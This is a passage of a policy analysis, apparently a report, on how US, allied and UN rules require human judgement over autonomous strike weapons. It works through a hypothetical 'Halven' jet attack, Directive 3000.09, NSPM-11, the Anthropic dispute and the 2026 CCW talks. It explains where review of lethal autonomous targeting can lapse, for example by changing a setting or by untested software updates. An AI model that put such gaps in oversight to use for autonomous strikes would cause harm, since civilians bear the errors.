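The exemption depends on what the Air Force intends, but the software may be capable of more. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. If a strike jet worked the same way, someone could turn it into an autonomous weapon by changing a setting, even though no senior official had reviewed it as one. The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for preventing this, but doesn't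 require a lock in the software.

Some operator-supervised defensive weapons are also exempt from the senior review, provided they select only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The exemption covers weapons that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations. The Halven commander forbade the jets to fire back at a launcher that attacked them. If the designers had included that function and given the pilot a way to interrupt it, they could have argued that it needed no senior review, but they would have had to count the launcher as equipment even though launchers usually have crews.

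### A jet that selects its own targets

If the Air Force wanted the jet to follow the original Halven instruction and attack any vehicle that scores high enough as one of three launcher models, the jet would be an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definitions. It would be semi-autonomous if the planners had selected a specific target group, but that term covers a particular formation of tanks, not every tank of a particular model. A collaborative combat aircraft under orders to fire at every hostile fighter in an area would also be an autonomous weapon.

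Some cases remain unclear under the directive. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A pilot who selects four launchers parked together and then loses sight of them would face the same uncertainty.

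None of the exemptions covers a jet that searches a valley for targets to attack, so three officials have to approve it before formal development begins. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify, among other things, that the design:

- lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement
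- keeps attacks within the intended time and area
- accounts for risks to anyone and anything that isn't a target
- limits the chance and consequences of failure.

They also check that the testers have a realistic plan and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The jet easily meets the limits of time and area, because it searches a fixed valley between 0430 and 0545. The risk to other people is much harder to judge. In the first Halven calculation, about 17 percent of the jets' attacks hit the wrong vehicle, and the directive gives the three officials no figure to compare that with. They would also want to know how the jet would treat a clinic that was missing from its protected list. They could reasonably refuse approval, or limit it to places without civilians.

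If the project continues, three officials review it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The earlier review accepted plans, but for this one testers must have shown that trained people can use the controls to exercise judgement, and that engineers can reprogram the jet quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes, such as new terrain or different data, that could cause failures. The directive counts any operational use as fielding, so the Air Force would need this review even if it called its jets prototypes.

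The approval would cover a type of jet and its intended use, but the attack at Halven would still depend on the rules of engagement and the commander. If the Air Force later modified the jet so that its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differed substantially from those approved, it would have to repeat the senior review. For example, if a jet had been approved for attacking warships in open sea, an upgrade that let it hunt launchers among farms would almost certainly require a new review.

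The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The design rule still applies under a waiver, as does the armed services' separate duty to carry out a legal review. But a waiver is most likely at the start of a war, when commanders most want the jets and before testers have learned much about the enemy's decoys.

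### The legal weapons review and software updates

A state conducts a legal weapons review before fielding a weapon, to check that it can be used lawfully. Countries that have joined Protocol I must review every new weapon. The United States has not joined, but its own directives require the same check. Lawyers ask whether any rule bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether people can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider the weapon's expected use, so a favourable review doesn't make any particular attack lawful.

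The answers in a legal review of an ordinary bomb rarely change afterwards. But a jet that selects its own targets relies on software to distinguish a launcher from a lorry. If lawyers approved the jet because one version rarely confused the two, and the next version often mistook covered lorries for launchers, their conclusion would rest on tests of software the jet no longer runs.

The directive requires a legal review for an intended "modification" as well as for a new weapon, but it doesn't specify which software updates count as modifications. Engineers might regard retraining on new pictures of the same three launchers as routine maintenance. An update of about that size led to the deaths of the farmer and three children in the Halven example. The testing rules are stricter. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must go through appropriate checks that critical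 safety features still work.

Repeating the whole legal review for every software update would itself cause harm, because a correction that stops jets from attacking lorries shouldn't wait weeks for approval. The Pentagon can ask lawyers to work faster, as it did by setting a ten-day target for reviewing counter-drone weapons, but software teams may release updates even faster than that.

New software rules may help lawyers work out what has changed. Under guidance that took effect in September 2026, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which AI models and important datasets they used. But the reviewers look for bugs and security flaws, and may know nothing about the law of targeting.

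During the first review, the lawyers could decide which changes would undermine their conclusion, such as a new target category, use in a different kind of terrain, or a higher rate of false alarms on a fixed test set of civilian vehicles. Engineers could then install minor corrections at once and send any of these changes back for review. This would work only if the test set included covered lorries, so the lawyers would need help from people who know the places where the jets will fly.

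### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and called for a review of it every year. News coverage up to early December mentioned no published update, so the 2023 text remains the latest publicly known version. The Pentagon could have issued a new one without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

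The memorandum has little detail on what the update should contain. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and controllable means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That definition could cover a pilot who approves each shot, or a commander who reads a report afterwards and changes the settings for the next mission. The president did not tell the Pentagon whether to keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

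Annual reviews of the directive make sense for a technology that changes this quickly, though they could disrupt long projects. A jet might pass its development review under one version of the directive and, two or three years later, face its fielding review under a different one. The Pentagon would then have to decide whether the earlier approval was still valid.

### The Anthropic dispute

The memorandum also covers suppliers, and CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that observers largely saw this part as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. The AI company's models were already helping American forces find targets. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

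Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that their mistakes would endanger troops as well as civilians. It accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be needed for defence. It also considered domestic mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and argued that the law and the chain of command should set the limits on military operations, without a private company having a veto. The Pentagon then blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by 1 October, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

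The Pentagon's case is strongest during a mission. If a supplier could switch off recognition software over Halven, the pilot might lose the jets while the transports were taking off. Nobody elects a company's managers, and a commander who used software from five suppliers might have to follow five sets of limits. The company's case is stronger before a contract is signed. It knows more than its customer about how its models fail. If it declines to sell them for a certain use, the government can look for another supplier. A promise to stay within the law adds little protection, because no American law bans autonomous weapons in general and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

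NSPM-11 covers both situations. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier that discovered the fault with covered lorries could still warn the Air Force, but it could not withdraw the faulty version itself. An officer would therefore need the authority to ground the jets as soon as the warning arrived.

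### The Senate's draft law

Some senators want to make the standard harder for the Pentagon to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the standard into law. The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This goes further than the directive's central rule, which requires only that the design allow people to exercise judgement. A pilot who approved every target without looking would defeat the law's purpose, however well the equipment was designed.

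The draft is also more specific about equipment. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would help anyone investigating the attack on the Halven lorry. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so pilots could report that the software had labelled a lorry as a launcher even if they had caught the mistake in time.

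The committee gave much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose staff Hegseth had cut by about half. The Arms Control Association says the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft, which would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Lethal autonomous weapons would stay legal if their use involved enough human judgement, so the draft is less strict than news reports have made it sound. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

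Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, contributed the draft's language on "ultimate human responsibility". He had introduced a separate bill on 4 June, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision would effectively override NSPM-11 by keeping humans in the process of attack. The provision would limit what the Pentagon could put in its update, but Pentagon lawyers could still argue that a commander who approves an area and a time before take-off has exercised appropriate judgement.

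The committee largely followed a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* comes closest to defining "appropriate levels of human judgment". It sets two levels, based on the risk to human life if a weapon fails. The risk is little or none at level 1 and moderate to high at level 2, where a strike jet would be. But these are levels of danger, and the bill doesn't specify what a person must know or do at either. Its review requirements for weapons are the same at both.

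In some ways the Coons-Reed bill is looser than the directive. The directive requires three approvals, while the bill would have one under secretary verify each weapon and consult the vice chairman before fielding. Weapons exempt from the directive's senior review must still meet its design rule. The bill would free exempt weapons from the general duty to ensure human judgement, but not from its ban on lethal force without such judgement. The defence secretary could also exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, if a review found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee in Congress objected within 30 days. Such an exemption is defensible if the comparison is fair, but 30 days gives congressional staff little time to check classified test results.

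Each verification would last three years, and a "substantially similar" variant of an approved weapon would count as approved. A jet's software could change dozens of times in that period, so officials' interpretation of "substantially similar" would largely determine which versions needed new approval. An under secretary could also waive an updated legal review for a weapon being sent to a conflict.

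The draft may never become law. The House of Representatives passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. ARI, an advocacy group that supports the Senate's approach, complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did not strengthen human oversight. Also in July, the Senate failed to get enough votes to begin debating its bill. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the compromise by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the proposal could well return.

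### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command and would bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo of 30 November called for the Pentagon to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin limited operations by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

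A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. The Senate draft would provide for one, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggested in December that the final bill might not. According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass a law.

The command would complicate Directive 3000.09, which gives most design, testing and training duties to the armed services and makes combatant commanders responsible for proper use. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it might both develop a jet and send it into combat. Staff who had promised to deliver the jet by a certain date might also have to certify that operators were ready to use it. The directive already gives Special Operations Command both sets of duties. The senior review would still be an outside check,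 unless the deputy secretary waived it. The command's official mission, as Vincent quotes it, emphasises building uncrewed weapons quickly and cheaply and does not mention human judgement.

### The argument over "appropriate"

American diplomats said in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. Just Security lists factors that might matter, including the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon could fail. A ship under missile attack might sink if the Pentagon required a human to approve every shot, but if every weapon had the freedom that the ship needs, jets could attack farm lorries without anyone looking at them.

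Critics, including the Arms Control Association, reply that nobody has defined "appropriate", and Just Security agrees that the standard has no formal or agreed definition. The Pentagon's own doctrine writers also seem to have wanted firmer guidance. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, their unpublished April 2026 chapter warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

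A single number for every weapon would be a mistake, but someone has to turn "appropriate" into a specific requirement for each one. Three officials in effect do this during the senior review. They don't have to publish their reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether they have ever refused a weapon for leaving people too little judgement. For a strike jet, they could state in writing what the pilot must see, how much time the pilot must have to decide, and how many planted mistakes trained pilots must catch in tests. They could set different figures for a ship's gun, which would keep the standard flexible while still making it possible for a weapon to fail.

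Some of the guidance reviewers are supposed to rely on is also unfinished. They must verify that a weapon using AI is consistent with the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the pathway's 64 planned efforts, according to the audit reported by Military Times. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The audit also surveyed ten AI projects, and four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets, KJZZ reported. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding, so this did not break any rules.

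### Which human tasks the directive covers

The directive deals mainly with testing a weapon and with equipping and training the people who supervise it. It leaves much of the rest to commanders, the rules of engagement and military law.

| Human task | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Attacks that fit the commander's intentions, within a set time and area | How the commander states the purpose, and what happens when it no longer applies |
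| Authorising an attack | Senior approval of some autonomous weapons; appropriate care by anyone who authorises their use | Who may approve a particular target, and for how long |
| Accepting risk | Realistic tests, and a rate of unintended attacks at "acceptable levels" | The acceptable number of mistakes |
| Supervising the aircraft | Clear controls, feedback on the system's status, and trained operators | How many jets a pilot may command, and how long each decision should take |
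| Answering for the result | People remain responsible for the AI they use, and relevant staff can audit the technology | Who answers for a wrongful strike, and who may see the records |

The directive does not set a score that pilots must reach, even for supervision. An air force could train and certify a crew and send it to Halven without checking whether the crew had improved at spotting a farm lorry.

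## What allies and the United Nations talks require

Directive 3000.09 applies only to American forces. If the second pilot, who takes over the Halven jets at 0520, flew for Britain, the British government would decide how much of the same attack a person must control. American allies have written their own standards, and diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade looking for one that every military power would accept.

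### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard than the American one. Their standard, called meaningful human control, would require humans to keep real control over each use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of weapons, introduced the phrase in 2013. The word "meaningful" rules out control in name only, such as a person pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

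The group worries mainly about what the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know. In comments on a UN draft, Article 36 (2024) quoted the point by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, that the user doesn't choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The draft also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", which Article 36 welcomed. Under that rule, a jet whose pilot approved every label without looking would have counted as autonomous. By December 2025 the draft no longer contained that sentence.

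The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify how much control is enough. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which they called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system, people as well as machines, to change its behaviour when the human reasons that matter or the relevant facts change. The original Halven instruction fails this test because the jets would attack the same launchers even if fog had grounded the transports. Under the revised permissions, the pilot can hear about the fog and withhold approval, so the jets and pilot together could pass.

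Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The strike on the farm lorry probably fails this requirement, because the supplier's engineers understood the fault but knew nothing of the mission, and the pilot who knew the mission had trained on the old software.

Under these conditions, human approval of each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient. A jet that has lost its radio link could meet them if its software responded properly to the facts, and a pilot who presses the button could fail them. Their weakness is that responsiveness comes in degrees and the theory sets no minimum. Testers could measure part of it by changing one fact at a time in a simulator, such as adding a painted sheet to the gymnasium roof, and recording whether the jets hold their fire.

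Meaningful human control has some support among American military lawyers. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should adopt it.

### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this involvement by supervising the weapon live or by setting its limits beforehand. A British commander could therefore argue that the original Halven instruction complied, since it fixed the area, the time and the types of vehicle.

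That flexibility matters because British ministers are thinking about using it. The armed forces minister quoted in Carey's article on zones wanted the option to remove the human from the loop. The remark is good evidence that the government is considering strikes without human intervention, but not that ministers have approved any. The 2022 policy contains no promise that a person would approve each strike.

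In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, the United States and its allies committed to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility. They also agreed that people should be able to trace and explain what an AI system does, that the system should be reliable within defined uses, and that someone should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. These political commitments cover all military AI, from maintenance software to missiles, and don't specify who may approve an attack.

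China's 2022 paper for the UN talks separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable one stays under human control and can be suspended at any time. If a ban covered only weapons with all five unacceptable features, it would restrict China very little, because few armed forces want a weapon they can't stop. A jet that people could switch off would fall outside the ban even if it selected every target itself. It is unclear whether that jet would also count as being under human control, as an acceptable weapon must be.

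Russia's wording is the loosest. Its delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide the "specific forms and methods", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. It could therefore describe almost any arrangement as human control. Britain and NATO are more specific about the measures they expect, but the word "appropriate" leaves each government much of the same freedom.

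### From principles to a draft

Governments negotiate over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule.

In 2019 the states in the United Nations talks adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm, among other things, that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The United States helped write the principles and has cited them since, according to the Lieber Institute. The principles would not help the Halven commander decide how many jets one pilot should supervise.

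In 2023 governments asked the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft elements of a more detailed instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding. The central standard in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise that included "control" but not "meaningful".

Under the draft, states should put the standard into practice by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope, and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously. The original Halven instruction met the first three restrictions. It named three models of launcher, ran from 0430 to 0545 and covered one valley, but it did not cap the number of attacks.

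Still, the draft contained no numbers, so a planner could follow it and set very weak limits. A search area, for example, could be a valley or a whole province. The draft also presented the measures as things states "should" do, while describing human judgement and control itself as "needed".

The draft also said that a weapon must not significantly change its mission parameters without human involvement, and that people must be able to deactivate it in time. Lawyers were to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon selected its targets. Under this rule, they would have reviewed the software update behind the lorry strike if officials had recognised its effect.

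The draft also restricted autonomous weapons to military objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a narrower rule that would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and criticised a later draft for having no such restriction. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while it carries them, and it may be full of passengers again by the time a weapon finds it, whereas a launcher is still a military object. The ICRC's rule would let the Halven jets hunt launchers but not lorries suspected of carrying ammunition, though the software could still mistake one for the other.

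The ICRC also sought a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it doubts that such weapons could reliably spare the wounded or those trying to surrender. The draft did not include this ban.

### Good faith and care

In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute. American diplomats argued that the law already requires human judgement when commanders apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, and repeated that no fixed threshold could suit every weapon.

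The proposed wording describes how a person should behave, while "control" describes what the person can make the weapon do. The Halven pilot approved the attack on the lorry in good faith, and arguably took as much care as eight seconds and a poor picture allowed. The same would be true of a commander who sent jets out with sensible orders and then lost contact with them. Yet either might have been unable to prevent a wrongful strike. Good faith and care are fair standards for judging a person afterwards, but they do little to specify what equipment that person needs.

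The American objection is valid against crude forms of control. A rule requiring an operator to steer a weapon throughout its flight, for example, would be useless under jamming. But none of the UN drafts required that, and the term "context-appropriate" would have allowed a ship's gun to work differently from a strike jet.

### What disappeared in September 2026

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the Thursday, with a day and a half left, its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised text. He had removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already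 exist. Austria regretted the removal but stayed constructive. Switzerland warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk.

More deletions followed. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* summarises, in Korean, a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. According to that summary, American and Russian diplomats intensively rewrote the text over about the last 15 hours of the talks. Each country brought around ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The American and Russian foreign ministries did not answer the Post's questions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also names the two countries among those that weakened the text.

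The group adopted its report by consensus. The official date is 4 September, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The chairman had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing the official date. Delegates met again the following week, and the United Nations transcript records many of them describing what the report had kept and lost. Their statements and Human Rights Watch's account can be used to compare the report with the December draft.

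| December 2025 draft | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention | Kept, with more detail |
| Requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Requires "control and human judgment" |
| Bans use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Removed |
| Tells states not to make or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Removed |
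| Asks for due regard to ethical considerations | Removed |
| Stops a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters | Removed |
| Calls for legal review of modifications that significantly affect targeting | Removed |
| Applies its rules to design and development as well as use | References to design and development removed |
| Calls for measures against unintended bias | Kept |
| Holds that accountability cannot pass to a machine | Kept |

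The delegates' statements are less clear about what became of the four limits on targets, duration, area and engagements. Norway said the report listed only some of the measures needed to maintain human control. The ICRC said the report restated general rules without giving the specific guidance that developers and users of these weapons need. The group's 2023 report, which the United States and Russia both accepted, had included similar limits on targets, duration and area, so these were not radical demands.

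The summer drafts had also required a weapon's targeting functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, words that were all later removed. Brazil told the September meeting that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version, but the December draft didn't contain them. The chairman acknowledged that some delegations thought the terms had no agreed legal meaning. That objection has some basis, since a "reliable" recognition system might make one mistake in a hundred or one in ten thousand. But the same problem applies to NATO's principles, which include reliability, traceability and explainability, and to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include the first two. The United States has accepted these words in its own policy and in a NATO strategy, while helping to remove them from a text that might become a treaty.

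Losing the review of modifications would matter most for jets like those at Halven, because a government can now follow the report without asking its lawyers about a software update. The American delegate said the group had run out of time to address when and how to review modifications. France and Ireland listed the subject among the gaps.

The report improved on the directive in one respect: it would cover some jets that escape the American senior review because of their intended use. This is because the chairman stated for the record, before the report was adopted, that a weapon fits its description if it "is capable of" selecting and engaging targets alone, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript.

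He also read "specific group of targets" much as the American directive does, to mean a group that the people who plan or carry out the attack have picked out themselves. On that reading, the jets would again count as autonomous weapons under the original Halven instruction.

The new phrase "control and human judgment" has an odd word order, probably because it keeps "control" while avoiding "human control", which the Americans had rejected. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy noted that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. A pilot who approves each launcher does so directly, while a commander who sets an area and a time before take-off presumably does so indirectly. The report doesn't appear to rule out indirect judgement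 and control for a valley full of lorries.

Some governments read even this text narrowly. Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and should not imply constant, direct human control. It added that provisions using the word "must" bind each state only as far as its existing obligations go. Türkiye has not joined Protocol I, and it builds the armed Kizilelma drone. A government that reads the report this way can accept all of it without expecting to change its aircraft.

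### Two more years

By the end of the September session, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, according to Human Rights Watch. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so this majority isn't enough to start negotiations.

The members met in November for their review conference, held about every five years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters' account in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, describes Russia as leading the opposition. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction from the first day but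 said the American delegation looked for a compromise.

Other countries' positions are less clear. The same summary lists NATO states among those willing to support a protocol, then names Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye among the opponents of a binding protocol. In September France had said it could accept a mandate to negotiate, but would also work on a mandate that everybody could support. Some of these governments may have backed a treaty in principle while preferring a weaker agreement to none.

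According to Anews, governments ended the talks by giving the expert group two years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations.

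The mandate is stronger than its predecessor, which required only elements of an instrument, but Russia and the United States will have the same veto in 2028 as in 2026. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with cluster munitions in 2008. However, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums, and Singapore argued that a treaty without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective.

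### What Washington and Beijing reportedly agreed

While diplomats argued in Geneva, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The American delegation told the conference that the two leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in November 2026. Neither government included that agreement in a written statement after the talks.

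Even if both leaders meant it, "involved" is a low standard. The engineer who set the score for a launcher label was involved in the Halven attack, and so was the commander who read a one-page summary. An understanding between the two countries is more useful when it covers a specific decision. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi publicly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrow enough for each side to know what would break it. For strike aircraft, an equally clear promise might be that no uncrewed jet will attack a crewed ship or aircraft without a person's approval.

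### The wordings against the five tasks

The table compares each wording with the tasks people had to perform at Halven. Every government listed accepted the 2019 principle that humans remain responsible, so the last column lists only what each wording adds to that principle.

| Wording | Setting the purpose | Authorising an attack | Accepting risk | Supervising the aircraft | Answering for the result |
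|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, under the two conditions | The system must respond to changes in human reasons | No named post | No error rate | People and machine together must respond to the facts | At least one person understands the system and can fairly take the blame |
| Britain: context-appropriate human involvement | Not covered | Depends on context | Depends on context | Live, or through limits set beforehand | Little added |
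| NATO: appropriate judgment and care | Not covered | No named post | Reliable within defined uses | People can switch the system off | Traceable and explainable systems |
| China: acceptable weapons stay under human control | Not covered | No named post | No indiscriminate weapons | People can suspend the weapon at any time | Little added |
| Russia: human control in forms each state chooses | Left to states | Left to states | Left to states | Left to states | Left to states |
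| US proposal: good faith human judgement and care | Not covered | Judgement in good faith | Care, without a measure | Care, without a measure | A standard for judging conduct |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Not covered | Responsible chain of command; a human assesses legal duties | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Timely deactivation, clear interfaces and training | Internal investigations of possible violations |
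| UN report, September 2026 | Not covered | Control and human judgment, direct or indirect | People must be able to understand the anticipated effects | Some measures for control | Accountability measures with few practical details |

Only the philosophers' version covers the purpose of an attack. A commander could satisfy every government's wording without telling anyone that the transports were the reason for the attack, or what the jets should do if the flights were cancelled.

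### Whether existing law is enough

Governments that oppose a treaty point out that the law already forbids the attacks people fear, such as bombing a clinic that nobody is misusing. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* makes a strong version of this argument. It holds that attackers must verify the specific object they are about to hit, not just its category, and cites Danish, Norwegian and American military manuals as support. A person who selects the target beforehand can finish verifying it before launching the weapon.

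If this reading is correct, existing law is stricter than most of the wordings in the table. The Halven planners could not fulfil their duty by approving three launcher models, because nobody would have verified that a particular vehicle was one of them. A vague treaty could then do harm, because a government might claim that the treaty's limits on area and time had replaced the duty to check.

But governments don't all accept the same version of the law. The duty to verify targets appears in Protocol I, which neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined, and it requires only what is "feasible", which depends on circumstances. One government might conclude that recognition software with a good test record verifies a launcher well enough, while another might insist that a person look at it. Austria told the September meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine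 the law. At Halven, the British and American pilots could follow different rules for the same jet.

Supporters of a treaty also want limits that existing law doesn't state explicitly. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes restricting the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. These limits are easier to apply than proportionality because a commander can check before take-off that a jet may attack no more than once before a person looks at the result, and an investigator can check this afterwards without deciding what anyone believed.

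The ICRC adds that treaties have successfully banned or restricted landmines and cluster munitions. The record of these treaties is mixed. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. States that do join tend to keep such promises until a dangerous neighbour makes them risky to keep. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

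Military planners worry, and American diplomats argue, that fixed standards for autonomous weapons would handicap their forces against enemies who ignore them. Senior American officials have said they may be compelled to develop such weapons if competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Jamming makes the worry realistic. A treaty could allow for this by setting different rules for warships in open sea and vehicles among farms, but negotiators would have to write those differences into the text.

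Verification is a harder problem that better wording won't solve. Inspectors can count missiles and measure a gun, but two uncrewed jets can look identical even if only one needs a pilot's approval, and a technician could change the setting after the inspectors leave. Sealed flight records might reveal a violation, but only if a government handed them over after a strike. This is a reason to expect less from a treaty, but not to prefer existing law, which has the same weakness.

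A treaty's effect would depend on what it contained. A Lieber Institute commentary concluded that the September report does little more than repeat existing law. Making that report binding word for word would therefore change little about how an air force plans an attack. A binding version of the December draft would change more, especially if governments had to declare a maximum number of attacks for each type of weapon and review every update that affected targeting. There is a strong case for making those provisions binding, but a weak one for adding another general promise of human control.

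Governments can become more specific before 2028. In September, India and the United States suggested that states exchange information about how they apply the rules to these weapons. An air force could disclose how long its pilots get to examine a target and how many planted mistakes they catch. Türkiye has said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, so such exchanges could probably cover procedures and test results at most.
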